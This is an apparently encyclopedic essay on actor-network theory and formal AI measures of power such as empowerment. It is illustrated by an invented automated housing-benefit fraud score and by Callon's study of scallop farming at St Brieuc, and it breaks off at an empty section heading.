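# Agency shared among people, devices and texts: actor-network theory and formal measures of power

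## What actor-network theory and formal measures of power each describe

Actor-network theory is an approach in sociology that explains events by tracing the links among the people, things and texts that jointly produce them. Michel Callon, Bruno Latour, John Law and Madeleine Akrich developed it from around 1980, at first to study scientists and engineers. They treated power as a result of linking these elements, and they counted things and texts, as well as people, as able to act. Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) instead measure power by choosing one agent, drawing a boundary around it, and calculating how much it could affect its surroundings. Both approaches apply to an automated decision, and people who use them can disagree about who is in charge of it.

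In an invented but ordinary case, a man claims housing benefit through an online form. A program compares his answers with past claims and scores the risk of fraud from 0 to 100. A written rule at the benefits office requires caseworkers to suspend payment on any claim scoring above 70 and ask for more documents. His claim scores 74, partly because he mistyped the date on which his last job ended. A caseworker opens the file, reads the score and clicks "suspend". She could have overridden the score by writing a justification, but she has about six minutes per file and her screen does not show why the score is high. Who controls this decision? The caseworker clicked, but a manager chose 70 rather than 80, the program's developers decided how much a job date should weigh, and the man would have been paid if he had entered the right date.

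A sociologist who uses actor-network theory would follow the claim from the form to the letter rather than begin by choosing among these candidates. She would write down whatever altered the claim's course, including the date field, the past claims, the rule, the six minutes and the click. She would describe people and software in the same vocabulary, following Callon's rule of generalised symmetry. She would also ask how the score came to stand for the man's honesty, so that nobody in the office felt a need to phone him. Actor-network writers call this kind of process translation, in which one actor redefines others and comes to speak for them. On her account, people assembled the office's hold over the claim and have to maintain it. It would weaken if, for example, the caseworkers stopped believing the scores.

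To use a formal measure of power, an AI researcher must first choose whose power to measure. If she chooses the caseworker, she lists what the caseworker can do (suspend, pay, override) and what the caseworker can see afterwards, and treats everything else as the environment. She then calculates how much the choice among those actions could change what follows. One measure she could use is empowerment, the maximum information, in bits, that an agent's actions could carry into what it later senses. If the caseworker would see the same suspended claim whatever she clicked, her empowerment would be zero. Measuring the power of the program or the whole office would require a different calculation.

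### Where the theory came from

The theory developed largely at the Centre de Sociologie de l'Innovation, a research institute within the École des Mines, an engineering school in Paris. *Michel Callon (1945-2025)*, the centre's obituary, describes Callon as an engineer with a postgraduate degree in economics who joined in the late 1960s, studied the development of electric vehicles, became director in 1982 and brought Latour in. It lists Latour, Akrich and Law as the theory's other architects. Latour worked at the centre until 2006, while Law was based in England. *Bruno Latour*, the centre's memorial page, records that the group first called its approach the sociology of translation. Latour died in 2022 and Callon on 28 July 2025.

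Their starting point was science studies, a field that took shape in the late 1970s when sociologists began to watch scientists at work, especially during controversies. Lezaun (2017), in *Actor-Network Theory*, highlights *Laboratory Life* (1979), in which Latour and Steve Woolgar followed how researchers at the Salk Institute in California produced facts. The first edition was subtitled "The Social Construction of Scientific Facts", but they dropped "social" from the second, in 1986, because they had come to think that the word no longer explained anything. Lezaun connects this with the group's setting in an engineering school, which was geographically close to the academic sociology of Paris but institutionally well outside it. The group openly rejected the habit of explaining technical disputes by social causes, and counted society among the things it wanted to explain.

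Latour (1999), in *On recalling ANT*, listed four things wrong with the name "actor-network theory": the words "actor", "network" and "theory", and the hyphen. He described the approach as a crude method for learning from the people and things under study without deciding beforehand what they can do. Actor-network theory is a way of describing, and it has no axioms or quantities to compare with those of formal measures, which are a way of calculating. The conflict between the two mostly concerns what each leaves out.

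### Actants, and actors that are networks

The group needed a word for participants that might or might not be human. They took "actant" from the semiotician A. J. Greimas, whose theory of meaning deals with the roles that characters and objects fill in a text. A magic ring in one folk tale may do the job that a loyal servant does in another, and "actant" covers both. Lezaun quotes Akrich and Latour (1992), who define an actant as "whatever acts or shifts actions" and hold that one finds out what it can do by putting it through trials. Latour (1997), in *On actor-network theory*, added that the word implies no motive and no human being, and described an actant as "something that acts or to which activity is granted by others".

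Something can meet one half of that last definition without meeting the other. A fraud score may change what happens to a claim. But a caseworker who would have suspended the claim anyway, on a hunch, might tell the claimant that the computer did it. Others then grant activity to the score although it made no difference to the suspension. Lezaun traces some of the sharpest criticism of early actor-network theory to a similar slide from attributed activity to actual activity. Latour's book on Louis Pasteur follows the actants that appear in fifty years of scientific journals, yet by the end it reads as a history of how Pasteur in fact became powerful. Someone who studies an automated system by collecting what people say and write about it runs the same risk.

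Callon applied the method early on to an electric car that engineers at Électricité de France (EDF), the French electricity utility, planned in the early 1970s. In *Society in the Making*, he describes how they also designed a society to go with the car. Renault would be reduced to making chassis and car bodies, another company would develop the motor and the batteries, a ministry would subsidise towns that bought electric vehicles, and consumers would stop treating the car as a status symbol. Callon also counts the batteries, fuel cells, catalysts and electrons as ingredients of the project. He argues that no ingredient ranks above another, because the project would fail just as badly if the catalysts became contaminated as if drivers rejected the car.

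The cheap catalysts meant to replace platinum quickly became contaminated, which made the fuel cells unusable and ended the prospect of a mass market for the electric car. After about three years of near silence, Renault's engineers pointed out that one of EDF's preferred batteries would need a national chain of service stations to change the used electrolyte. Protests against the ordinary motorcar also quietened. Callon credits the motorcar's recovery to Renault's engineers "in alliance with the contaminating catalysts". This explanation of the electric car's failure is hard to fault, and it is better than one that includes only companies and ministries. But "alliance" covers both a company that decided to fight and a chemical that could not have behaved differently, and a reader who wants to know who could have saved the project has to separate them.

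Actor-network theory also treats each actor as made up of other actors. As Law (1992) writes in *Notes on the Theory of the Actor Network*, "an actor is also, always, a network". He says that without his computer, colleagues, office, books, desk and telephone, he would no longer be a sociologist who writes papers and gives lectures. He grants that people have bodies and inner lives, but argues that the abilities we credit to a person depend on arrangements that extend well beyond the body. He extends this argument to machines, which depend on operators, users and repairers to work. For example, without her login, the case file and the legal authority of the office, the benefits caseworker could still have an opinion about the claim, but she could not suspend it. The scoring program would be an idle file without past claims to learn from and staff who have to read its output.

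According to Law, people talk of "the caseworker" or "the system" as if each were one thing because a network that works as a single block drops out of sight, and they see only the action and its apparent author. A television is one object until it breaks down, when the repairer finds a mass of components. As far as its small-business customers could tell, the Bank of Credit and Commerce International was a place to deposit money, until investigators found a web of questionable and partly criminal transactions. Law calls this effect punctualisation, and actor-network writers also speak of a black box. "The system suspended your claim" likewise treats a network as one thing. An appeal has roughly the effect of a breakdown, because somebody then has to find out which parts did what.

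Law concludes that the powerful differ from everyone else only in the networks that support them. He treats power as an effect of these networks, often a concealed one, whereas other sociologists treat it as a cause. An actor-network writer therefore finds it odd to ask how much power the manager possesses, because the manager's rule has an effect only as long as the software, the staff and the law keep carrying it out.

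### The agent and its environment

AI researchers, especially in reinforcement learning (the branch in which a program learns by trial and error), usually model an agent and an environment that interact in steps. At each step the environment is in some state, which includes everything about it that affects what can happen next. The agent receives an observation, which may show only part of that state, and chooses an action. The environment's next state depends on its current state, the action and possibly chance.

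If the caseworker is the agent, the state includes the man's true employment history, how the program weighs dates, and the rule. Her observation is only the number 74 and a form with a wrong date in it, and her actions are pressing the buttons on the screen. If the program is the agent, the observation is the filled-in form, the only action is to output a number, and the caseworker is part of the environment, like the database.

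Like "actant", "agent" in this picture does not imply a mind. A thermostat or a firm qualifies as long as someone can list its observations and actions. The two approaches agree on this point more than one would expect from their vocabularies.

Actor-network theory and formal measures of power differ over whether to draw a boundary around the agent. A researcher who wants a number must decide beforehand what belongs to the agent. Latour (in the 1997 paper) rejects any such line in principle. He writes that a network "is all boundary without inside and outside", and that the only question is whether two elements are connected. He lets the people and things under study settle how large an actor is. This keeps the analyst from assuming the answer in advance, but it also leaves no single thing to measure.

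A formal measure such as empowerment describes what an agent could do, whereas an actor-network description follows differences that somebody can trace. A caseworker who has never overridden a score has the same empowerment as one who does so every morning, if both have the same actions available with the same effects. But a power to override that nobody has used may leave no trace, though it might if the developers had adjusted the program for fear of being overruled. This is a weakness of actor-network descriptions for questions about control, since one often wants to know whether a person could have stopped something she let through.

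### Contribution, control and responsibility

The housing claim involves three relations that people confuse in everyday talk. Causal contribution means having made a difference to an outcome, whether or not one could choose. Control means being able to bring about, change or stop an outcome by choice. Responsibility means having to answer for an outcome, morally or legally.

Contribution is the easiest of the three to establish. The usual test is to change one item and hold the rest fixed. If the date had been right, the claim might have scored 66 and the office would have paid. The office would also have paid, despite the error, if the threshold had been 80. So the mistyped date, the threshold, the program and the caseworker all contributed. The list of contributors has no natural end, and we learn little about anyone's position from their being on it.

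Most items on the list have no control. The date cannot choose anything. The claimant chose what to type, but he didn't know about the score and could not have used his answers to steer the result. The manager controls the threshold, and through it thousands of claims at once, though perhaps not this one. The caseworker has this claim in front of her but no say over the rule. How much control she has depends on what would happen if she tried to use it. Formally, the override gives her the final decision. With six minutes and no view of the reasons behind the score, she can still reverse the outcome, but she can hardly tell when she should. The definition above counts this as a weak form of control, though some people would say it is not control in any sense worth having.

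Responsibility can fall on someone who neither contributed to an outcome nor had control over it. Suppose the law lets the man sue the office, and its director is responsible for what it does. If she took up her post the week after the suspension, she contributed nothing to it and could not have prevented it. A contractor who can change the program's weights at any time may have a great deal of control but owe the man nothing, because the contractor's agreement is with the office.

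Actor-network theory is strongest on contribution and weak by design on control. Latour concedes in the same 1997 paper that the approach is completely indifferent to providing a model of human competence, and control as defined here depends on the ability to choose. Law is more careful about responsibility than his critics sometimes allow. Treating people and objects alike is, he writes, "an analytical stance, not an ethical position", and it leaves people with the rights, duties and responsibilities they had before. He also observes that machines gain and lose attributes such as personal responsibility as people renegotiate the line between people and machines. A sociologist can thus record that the office's letter blames "the system" and show how that wording came about, but her description does not establish whether the office is entitled to the excuse.

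Formal measures come closer to describing control, since they concern what an agent's choices could change. They don't cover whether the agent understands the choice or what duties it has. The scoring program, whose output can send a claim down any of several routes, might well rank above the hurried caseworker on such a measure, but the man would still have to address his appeal to the office.

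## Describing people and things in the same terms

Callon's rule about using one vocabulary for people and things began as a complaint about other sociologists of science. By the early 1980s they had learned to report a scientific quarrel without assuming that the winner had been right. But Callon (1986), in *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, noticed that they dropped this caution whenever they turned from nature to society: "For them Nature is uncertain but Society is not." They would treat claims about solar neutrinos as open to dispute, then explain how the dispute ended by citing social classes, professional interests or the norms of science, as though nobody could dispute those.

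### Callon's three rules

Callon thought this habit spoiled the sociologists' style, theory and method. The style suffered because scientists and engineers argue about society all the time, and the sociologists left those arguments out or used them against the people who made them. He compares the result to a trial in which sociology judges natural science. The theory suffered because sociologists agree among themselves no better than the scientists they study. If nobody has settled whether classes or norms explain more, neither is a firm basis for explaining a dispute about neutrinos. The method suffered because the participants in a controversy are often still fighting over who they are and what they want. Callon asks whom one could have consulted, while EDF was promoting its electric car, to learn what Renault really wanted.

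He adopted three rules in response. Under agnosticism, the observer stays impartial about what people say of society and each other, as well as of nature, and censors none of it. She also doesn't fix an actor's identity while the participants are still negotiating it. Under generalised symmetry, she uses the same vocabulary for the technical and social parts of the story. Under free association, she gives up any prior division between natural and social events and watches how the participants themselves define and connect them.

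Callon does not say which rule addresses which difficulty, and they don't match one to one. Agnosticism addresses the censorship, but its ban on fixing identities too early also addresses the worry about Renault, as does free association. Generalised symmetry bears most directly on the theoretical difficulty. If knowledge of society is as uncertain as knowledge of nature, the observer isn't justified in using society to explain nature.

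The philosopher David Bloor, a founder of the sociology of scientific knowledge at Edinburgh, had proposed a narrower symmetry in the 1970s. He held that sociologists should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. For example, Louis Pasteur and Félix Pouchet disagreed about whether life can arise from lifeless matter. A sociologist who explains Pouchet's view by his loyalties must be ready to explain Pasteur's in the same way, rather than say that Pasteur followed the evidence while Pouchet followed his prejudices. Bloor's principle still allows sociologists to rely entirely on social causes. Callon's rule does not, because it treats Pasteur's allies in Paris as needing explanation as much as his microbes do.

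Callon lets the observer choose her vocabulary, though she must persuade her colleagues that she chose well, and he claims only that his own account is "no more, but no less valid, than any other". He forbids changing vocabulary partway through. This rule is in tension with agnosticism, because Callon admits that the participants do not use his vocabulary of translation. A fisherman would surely see a difference between a scientist talking him into a plan and a larva sticking to a net, and an observer who describes both in the same terms has overruled him on that point, even if she has censored nothing he said.

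### Latour's test for an actor

Callon's rules cover how to describe participants but not who or what counts as one. Latour supplies a test in *Reassembling the Social*, his 2005 introduction to the theory. He counts as an actor "any thing that does modify a state of affairs by making a difference". To apply this, he asks whether the thing makes a difference to the course of some other agent's action, and whether some trial would let somebody detect that difference. In his everyday examples, hitting a nail with a hammer is a different activity from hitting it without one, and running a company with bookkeeping is different from running it without.

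Latour's test is whether a thing makes a causal contribution. The written rule in the benefits office has no intentions, but it passes if caseworkers would pay some of the claims they suspend were the rule not there. This corresponds to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls agency "in a very broad sense", as opposed to the narrower sense that involves reasons and conscious intentions. Latour says that, between determining an action and having no part in it, a thing may allow, encourage, suggest, block or forbid it. He does not claim that hammers impose the hitting of nails.

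The test is harder to apply than the hammer example makes it seem. Suppose the office has both its written rule and a software setting that automatically suspends any claim above 70. If someone removes the rule, the setting still stops the payment, and if someone removes the setting, the caseworker still follows the rule. Removing either one alone makes no difference, although together they decide the outcome. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and the observer can deal with it only by removing both together or by tracing which one acted first. The result also depends on what she substitutes for the thing she removes. A threshold of 70 changes a great many claims compared with no threshold, but few compared with a threshold of 71.

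Latour wants the observer to run such trials before she decides what a thing is. *How Better to Register the Agency of Things* (Latour 2024) illustrates this with cotton. At the laboratory bench, people watch a material absorb water before they know its properties. Later they know it as "hydrophilic cotton" and can predict that it will absorb water because of what it is. Latour calls the absorbing on the bench a performance and the settled property a competence. The distinction is useful for automated systems, where people often start from the competence. People who say "the program detects fraud" are describing a competence, whereas an observer could register a performance, such as the program giving a score of 74 to a form with a wrong date on it.

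Latour also includes things in his accounts because he wants to explain why some people stay powerful. He draws on the primatologist Shirley Strum, who found that the baboons she studied had to work hard to create their social world, with little to bargain with except grooming, closeness and goodwill. Latour argues that a hierarchy built on social skill alone needs constant repair. People make their hierarchies last by tying them to "entities that don't sleep", so a sociologist who attributes this stability to "society" leaves out whatever maintains it. This is a good argument for looking at files, walls and software in any study of domination, but it gives no reason to think that files act in any sense beyond making a difference.

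### A method or a doctrine

One can accept all this as advice to an observer and still reject it as a theory of what exists. As advice, "the score is an actor" means roughly "find out what the score changed before deciding that it doesn't matter". Such advice can be useful or useless, but it cannot be false. Callon calls his rules methodological principles, and Law later described the approach as a family of "tools, sensibilities and methods of analysis" (quoted in *What has become of critique*).

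Other passages in the same literature sound like claims about what things are. *Working with Substance* presents the theory as a doctrine that things have no inherent qualities and are "network effects", which is close to the philosophical view that an object is only a bundle. The doctrine could be false. A chemist would say that the catalysts in EDF's fuel cells became contaminated because of what they were made of. According to the doctrine, their weakness lay in their links with everything around them, and a defender would have to explain why it recurs in every new set of links. Dave Elder-Vass, in an entry for *The Sage Encyclopaedia of Research Methods*, denies that the theory is a method or a methodology. He classes it with the broadly philosophical approaches to social science, which have implications for how people do research.

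The sociologist Edwin Sayes makes the fullest case for the methodological reading in *Actor–Network Theory and methodology* (2014). He distinguishes four senses in which Latour and others say that nonhumans have agency. First, nonhumans make lasting human societies possible, because they keep relations going when people are absent. Second, they act as mediators, which alter what passes through them rather than just standing in for a person. Third, they belong to moral and political associations, by which Sayes means only that logic, norms and legal sanctions are not the only things that shape moral choice. Fourth, they gather the actions of people from other times and places. David Banks, who reviewed the article for The Society Pages, gives the example of Robert Moses, the planner whose works still get in the way of New York commuters.

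None of these senses requires a mind. Sayes concludes that actor-network theory uses a "minimal conception of agency", separate from intention, subjectivity and free will, which covers "every entity that makes or promotes a difference". Latour (2014) called Sayes's article "very balanced" in *A useful clarification about non-humans and ANT*, so the minimal conception is at least not a hostile caricature of the theory.

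Sayes acknowledges that, on this reading, the theory cannot give a general account of how people, things and their associations vary across time and place, because researchers must find out afresh in each case what the participants can do. It can show how one office's scoring program came to settle claims, but not that such programs usually take decisions away from caseworkers. Banks thought the omission was more serious, and complained that Sayes had passed over critics, such as the philosopher Sandra Harding, who hold that the theory cannot locate structures of domination. In a reply under the review, Sayes said that his article had a narrower purpose, and pointed out that he had himself written that the theory makes it impossible to ask about responsibility.

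### Collins and Yearley's objection

The best-known attack on generalised symmetry concerns method, so the methodological reading does not answer it. Harry Collins and Steven Yearley (1992) took the title of *Epistemological chicken* from the game in which children run across a road in front of traffic and the last to cross wins. Each new school in the sociology of science, they thought, was trying to win by doubting more than the school before it. They were willing to doubt natural scientists' claims in order to study them, but they wanted to take the social world for granted so that they could use it in their explanations. *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* calls Collins's position "sociological foundationalist".

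Collins and Yearley's targets include Callon's study of three researchers who hoped that scallop larvae in the Bay of Saint-Brieuc would anchor themselves to underwater collectors. Callon treats the larvae as participants who might or might not cooperate. Collins and Yearley ask how he could know what the larvae did. They argue that if he takes the biologists' word for it, he gives up what made the sociology of science distinctive, because he is explaining a scientific episode with the scientists' own findings. If he claims to know it independently, he must be at least as good a marine biologist as they are, or he is making it up. On this view, the apparently radical step of granting agency to scallops gives authority back to scientists and engineers, since they are the people who can say what scallops and machines do.

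Callon's text supports them. Before his story begins, he explains in his own voice that the scallops at Brest had dwindled because of starfish, a series of hard winters and year-round dredging. He also treats the researchers' statements about French and Japanese scallops as incontestable because nobody contradicted them.

Latour and Callon (1992), in *Don’t throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, understood their critics to be accusing them of bringing back naturalism, the idea that nature settles scientific disputes, and technical determinism, the idea that devices dictate what society does. They answered that their critics saw only one scale, with nature at one end and society at the other, so that any power granted to a scallop looked like power handed back to biologists. They wanted to explain how the same work produces both settled facts about nature and settled social groups. An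 observer can follow that work without vouching for any claim about larvae, by reporting that the researchers hauled up the collectors, counted what was on them and argued with colleagues over the number. The alternative, they said, was to swing back and forth between "two absurdities". Brey (2005), in *Artifacts as Social Agents*, reconstructs these as a world in which technology changes society by itself and a world in which only humans act.

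Their answer holds as long as the observer reports only what people did and said. The observer needs no biology to write "the researchers counted few larvae, and their colleagues accepted the count", but does need it to write "the plan was in trouble because few larvae had anchored". But Latour's own test requires statements of the second kind, because a larva that figured only in people's talk would have made no difference itself, and only the talk would have passed the test. So Collins and Yearley were right that generalised symmetry does not free the observer from relying on experts about things.

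But relying on experts concedes less than Collins and Yearley feared. Historians can use climate science to explain bad harvests and still ask how climate scientists came to agree. Collins and Yearley themselves rely on sociology, which is also contestable. Taking society for granted as a working stance does not answer Callon's point that sociologists have settled no more than the scientists have. Callon and Latour showed that anyone who uses society to explain nature, and never the reverse, must justify doing so. With the benefits program, the observer could test the software herself by resubmitting the man's form with the correct date and comparing the scores. Collins and Yearley could fairly reply that this was the expertise they had told her to acquire.

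### Intention and meaning

Other critics accept that things make a difference but object that describing people in the same way leaves something out. Olga Amsterdamska made a version of this objection in her 1990 review of Latour's book *Science in Action*. Taylor (2005) finds Latour's and Callon's accounts playful and anthropomorphic, and would like sociologists of science to ask more about the psychology of agents. Part of the trouble is that the word "agency" has more than one use. Krause explains in *Agency* that political theorists use it both descriptively, to identify where activity comes from, and normatively. Latour's test covers only the descriptive use.

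Brey gives the most careful version of the objection. He grants that a single vocabulary lets an observer state generalisations that cover both people and devices, without settling whether a feature of an object is physical or a matter of convention. But he argues that the description loses detail. People resist physical force by disabling or altering the thing that exerts it, and they resist symbols by producing other symbols. Their intentions, beliefs and motives also affect how they respond, and a vocabulary that has to fit door closers as well has no terms for these.

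Brey therefore proposes to keep the distinction between physical and social constraints, and to grade the physical ones by strength. A bridge with nine feet of clearance is a strong physical constraint because it stops a ten-foot bus whatever the driver thinks. A weak physical constraint exerts some force that a person can overcome. Pink clothes for baby girls are a social constraint, since they encourage people to treat the girls in stereotyped ways only because of what people take pink to mean. Many constraints are both physical and social. Victorian households kept a hard, plain bench in the hallway for waiting servants and tradesmen. The hardness was physical, but the bench also marked its users as inferior because Victorians saw plainness as fit for the lower classes. Brey is grading how objects constrain people, not how much of an agent each object is.

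Suppose one benefits office stops its caseworkers from paying claims above 70 by removing the "pay" button from the screen, while another leaves the button there and circulates a memo. If every caseworker obeys the memo, an account that describes people and things in the same terms can treat the two measures as equally strong, since Latour, on Brey's reading, measures a prescription by how far the people it addresses are disposed to comply. But a caseworker who becomes convinced that the program is wrong can ignore the memo that same afternoon, whereas she would need a programmer to restore the button.

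The best answer to Brey uses Latour's test. The observer can try to change the caseworker's mind and see what happens. The payments change in the office with the memo but not in the office without the button. If the observer gives the same reasons to a scoring formula, the score doesn't change. She has then found a difference between people and things by trial, without assuming it at the start, which is all Latour asks. He calls a "symmetry between humans and non-humans" absurd, and says he stopped using most of the language of symmetry because readers misunderstood it. He also cites psychologists who found that two-month-old babies can tell intentional movements from unintentional ones, and adds that "a difference is not a divide". Callon's rule permits the test too, because an observer may choose a vocabulary in which she asks whether each participant, human or not, would act differently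 if given a reason.

This answer defends the symmetrical method against the charge that it must treat people as things, but anyone who gives it must accept much of Brey's argument. To know which reasons to try on a caseworker, the observer has to know what the caseworker believes and how she read the memo, which one person may take as an order and another as advice. These are facts about meaning, and the observer cannot learn them by removing the memo and watching the payments. Brey notes that Latour, in his own case studies, regularly attributes intentions and desires only to the humans, and that his analyses are better for it. Brey would have analysts use the common vocabulary to find what a memo and a missing button share, and then use the older distinctions to work out how a caseworker could get around each.

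## How some actors come to speak for and control others

Callon described people and scallops in the same vocabulary to explain how some actors gain power over others. His case concerns scallop fishing in Brittany. French shoppers would pay very high prices for scallops at Christmas, but by the early 1970s the stock at Brest had nearly vanished and the catch in the Bay of St Brieuc was shrinking. In 1972 scientists and fishermen's representatives met at Brest to discuss whether they could farm scallops. Three researchers from CNEXO, a new public body for the study and use of the oceans, had travelled to Japan and seen scallops farmed there. Japanese growers hung collectors in the sea, where the larvae anchored and grew out of reach of predators. The growers then spread the young shellfish on the sea bed and harvested them two or three years later. But the scallop of St Brieuc, *Pecten maximus*,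 is a different species. Nobody at the meeting knew whether its larvae anchored, and the fishermen had only seen adults, in their dredges.

### From a question to a spokesperson

Callon divides the researchers' campaign into four moments, though he says they overlap in practice. The first is problematisation, in which an actor defines a problem so that others need its help. The researchers asked one question, whether *Pecten maximus* anchors, and described how everyone concerned was connected to it. They wrote that the fishermen would dredge up the last scallop and ruin themselves, but understood their long-term interests well enough to want the bay restocked. In their account, other scientists knew nothing about how the species lived in the sea and wanted to learn, and the scallops would accept a shelter that let them survive. The researchers argued that none of these groups could get what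 it wanted alone, and that each had to go through their question to get it. Callon calls a question in this position an obligatory passage point.

One can test whether a passage point is obligatory by looking for a way round it. The fishermen of St Brieuc had one, since they could go on dredging. Callon notes that prices and the way the scallops lay on the sea bed made it profitable to catch even the last of them. So only a fisherman who looked several years ahead had to care whether larvae anchor, and the claim that the fishermen looked that far ahead came from the researchers. When someone says that others must pass through them, this may be partly a hope. The man who claims housing benefit has no way round, because the office scores every claim and he cannot apply anywhere else.

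The next moment is interessement, a word Callon takes from the Latin for "to be between". An actor puts something between its intended allies and anyone else who might draw them away. For the larvae, the researchers used towlines, ropes carrying collectors. Each collector had a fine-meshed bag that let water through, kept the young scallops in and starfish out, and shielded the scallops from the currents and the fishermen's dredges. With the fishermen's delegates and the other scientists, the researchers needed only conversation and documents. They drew curves that showed the stock collapsing, and told the scientists that a full review of the literature had turned up almost nothing. Callon stresses that interessement can range from plain force to a simple request.

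If interessement works, it leads to enrolment, in which the others accept the roles laid out for them. The larvae were the hardest to enrol. The researchers put out six towlines, and four worked properly for a time. More larvae anchored in the innermost parts of the bay, where the tide ran weakest, and within five metres of the bottom. Collectors filled with straw, broom or vegetable horsehair slowed the scallops' growth, because the stuffing was too dense for water to circulate. Parasites interfered, and visitors shifted the lines and tangled the collectors. The researchers never matched the Japanese numbers, and some of the collectors caught nothing.

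The other scientists accepted the results on condition that the researchers acknowledge earlier work that had predicted, imperfectly, that the species could anchor. The researchers agreed, remarking drily that every real discovery brings forgotten precursors to light. The fishermen's delegates did not bargain. They watched "like amused spectators", in Callon's phrase, and had agreed in advance to accept whatever the specialists concluded.

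In the final stage, mobilisation, a few come to stand for the many. About a hundred larvae had anchored, and the scientists took them to show what an uncountable population in the bay would do. The researchers carried the collectors to their laboratory in Brest, opened them in front of colleagues and counted the larvae. Callon compares this with an election, in which fishermen vote and officials count the ballots. In both cases, a spokesperson emerges who can say what a silent crowd is or wants. The researchers turned the larvae into numbers and the numbers into curves, which were easier to present at a conference. In November 1974, three men in an amphitheatre at Brest spoke for the scallops, the fishermen and the specialists, nearly all of whom were absent. Callon writes that "to speak for others is to first silence those in whose name we speak."

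Counting larvae that attach to a net is only partly like counting votes in an election. A fisherman who votes knows he is choosing a delegate and can choose a different one next time, whereas a larva stuck to a net has chosen nobody. But both counts rely on the uncertain assumption that the many will do as the few did. A hundred larvae from the first trials are weak evidence about a whole bay, as is the agreement of a few delegates who didn't argue about the fishermen they represent.

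### Empty nets and a raid at Christmas

Both gambles failed. In later years the researchers put out their collectors again and pulled them up empty, which they blamed on water temperature, unexpected currents, predators and disease. The scallops that had grown from the first larvae lay on the sea bed inside a concrete belt, where the researchers meant to let them multiply. One Christmas Eve, within two years of the first anchorages, a crowd of fishermen broke into the reserve and took them. The researchers' scientific colleagues, the director of their laboratory and the organisations paying for the work grew sceptical.

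Callon calls both events dissidence. He says that the larvae on the first collectors turned out not to represent the others, and that the delegates turned out not to represent the fishermen. The researchers modified the collectors for the larvae, but began a large education campaign for the fishermen.

The larvae contributed to the failure, since the plan collapsed without them, but they had no control over it because they made no choices. The fishermen chose to fish the reserve and emptied it in one night. The researchers, who had spoken for everyone in 1974, could prevent neither the loss of the larvae nor the fishing. They had gained influence over colleagues, delegates and funders, but their control over the bay lasted only as long as the fishermen held back.

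Callon ends his paper by writing that translation results in a situation where "certain entities control others". He wants to explain how a few people obtain the right to represent the many silent actors they have mobilised. The theory predicts that power will be concentrated wherever translation succeeds, although the word "network" may suggest power shared among equals. Whoever occupies a passage point has a hold over everyone who has to use it, and mobilisation reduces the number who speak. A completely successful translation would leave only "voices speaking in unison". But Callon does not predict who will end up in control, or how long they will keep it.

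The St Brieuc fishermen, whom the researchers had claimed to represent, came out of the affair rather well, perhaps better than the researchers did. Callon mentions that in 1984 the fishermen earned about £25,000 a year after expenses, for five hours' work a week over six months of the year, and that the privileges they obtained and kept made them a social group. He gives their earnings only in a note, since his account ends while the researchers are still trying to recover.

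### Why people carry out a command

Latour (1986) makes the general argument in *The power of associations*, published in the same volume as the scallop study. He starts from the paradox that nothing happens when somebody merely has power, and that when somebody exerts it, other people do the acting. A manager at the benefits office who orders suspensions relies on her staff to carry them out, and if they ignore the order, nobody is suspended. Latour concludes that power is a consequence of what others do, so it cannot be the cause of their doing it.

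He contrasts two models of how a command travels. In the diffusion model, the command leaves a central source with a certain force and keeps moving unless something slows it. The strength of the source is then enough to explain obedience, and the observer looks for other causes only when somebody resists. In the translation model, the command has no force of its own. It passes along a chain of people, each of whom carries it on, drops it or alters it to suit their own projects.

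Suppose the manager's rule goes to three teams. The first suspends every claim above 70 because doing so clears the queue. The second does it because the team leader fears an audit. In the third, caseworkers phone the claimant before they decide, and they suspend half as many claims. Someone using the diffusion model would ask what went wrong in the third team. Latour would also ask what happened in the other two, where people obeyed for reasons that had little to do with the manager and could disappear without her knowing. If the audits stopped, the second team might stop following the rule even though she had changed nothing. In *Science in Action*, Latour applied the same contrast to the spread of machines.

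The translation model is better at explaining why orders fail and why the same order can have such different results. Its weak point is the first half of the paradox, because things do happen while a person merely has power. Staff often do what they think a manager would want, or avoid what she might punish, even though she has said nothing. Latour can answer that the staff do the acting here too. But the manager still has something that a trainee lacks, even on days when she gives no orders, and an account of power should be able to explain what it is.

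In "Power, discretion and strategy", a chapter in his edited collection *A Sociology of Monsters*, Law (1991) argues that power is an effect, but that people can still store and exercise it. In the book's introduction, he adds that nobody can "have power" unless "a set of relations is constituted and held in place". A bank deposit is similar. It is only the bank's readiness to pay, but the depositor still has money she can spend. Likewise, a manager's power consists of her staff's readiness to act on what she says, and she can plan around it for as long as that readiness lasts.

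Latour had denied that a ready-made "society" stores power and hands it to the powerful. Law's view that power can be stored is consistent with this, because he thinks it is stored only in relations that somebody maintains.

Stored power gives a person control only if they can choose how to use it. If the law fixed the threshold at 70, the manager's staff would obey her just as reliably, but she could not decide which claims they suspended. Whoever could amend the law would control the threshold. So an observer who finds that a hundred people follow a manager's instructions still has to find out whether the manager could have given different ones.

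### How an actor becomes large

Five years before the scallop paper, Callon and Latour (1981) argued in *Unscrewing the Big Leviathan* that a ministry is the same sort of thing as a claimant. The title refers to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who imagined the state as a giant, the Leviathan, made up of subjects who have agreed to let one sovereign speak for them. Callon and Latour refused to decide in advance which actors are large and which are small, and tried to show how actors create their own size. *Networks*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, quotes their complaint that sociologists "change their framework of analysis" when they move from a small actor to a big one. Callon and Latour thought this helped the big actor to look big.

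Callon and Latour explained an actor's size by what it has put into black boxes, meaning matters it has settled and no longer has to argue about every day. When a ministry caseworker opens a housing claim, she doesn't have to establish that the claimant exists, that his past wages were as recorded, or that the office may spend public money. Identity numbers, tax records and statutes settle all that for the ministry. The claimant can also rely on a few settled matters, such as his tenancy agreement, but he has to argue about nearly everything else. On this account, the ministry and the claimant do the same kind of thing, but the ministry has settled far more. The black boxes could reopen, for instance if a court ruled that the office had obtained the wage records unlawfully.

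In his essay on laboratories, Latour asked readers to set aside their belief in any real difference between small and large actors, "at least for the reading of this paper". This is reasonable as a temporary assumption, because anyone who starts out thinking that ministries are naturally powerful will not ask what keeps them powerful. Assuming it permanently is riskier, because an advantage that began as a difference of degree can become a difference of kind.

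Law illustrates this with two computers of his day, an IBM and an Acorn, which might differ little in price or quality. Once most people have bought the IBM, an Acorn owner cannot run their programs or read their disks. He adds that the change is reversible, for example by equipping an Acorn to read IBM disks. A ministry whose records other offices rely on is in a similar position to the IBM. The claimant could keep better records than the ministry and still find that nobody accepts them.

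### Whose network it is

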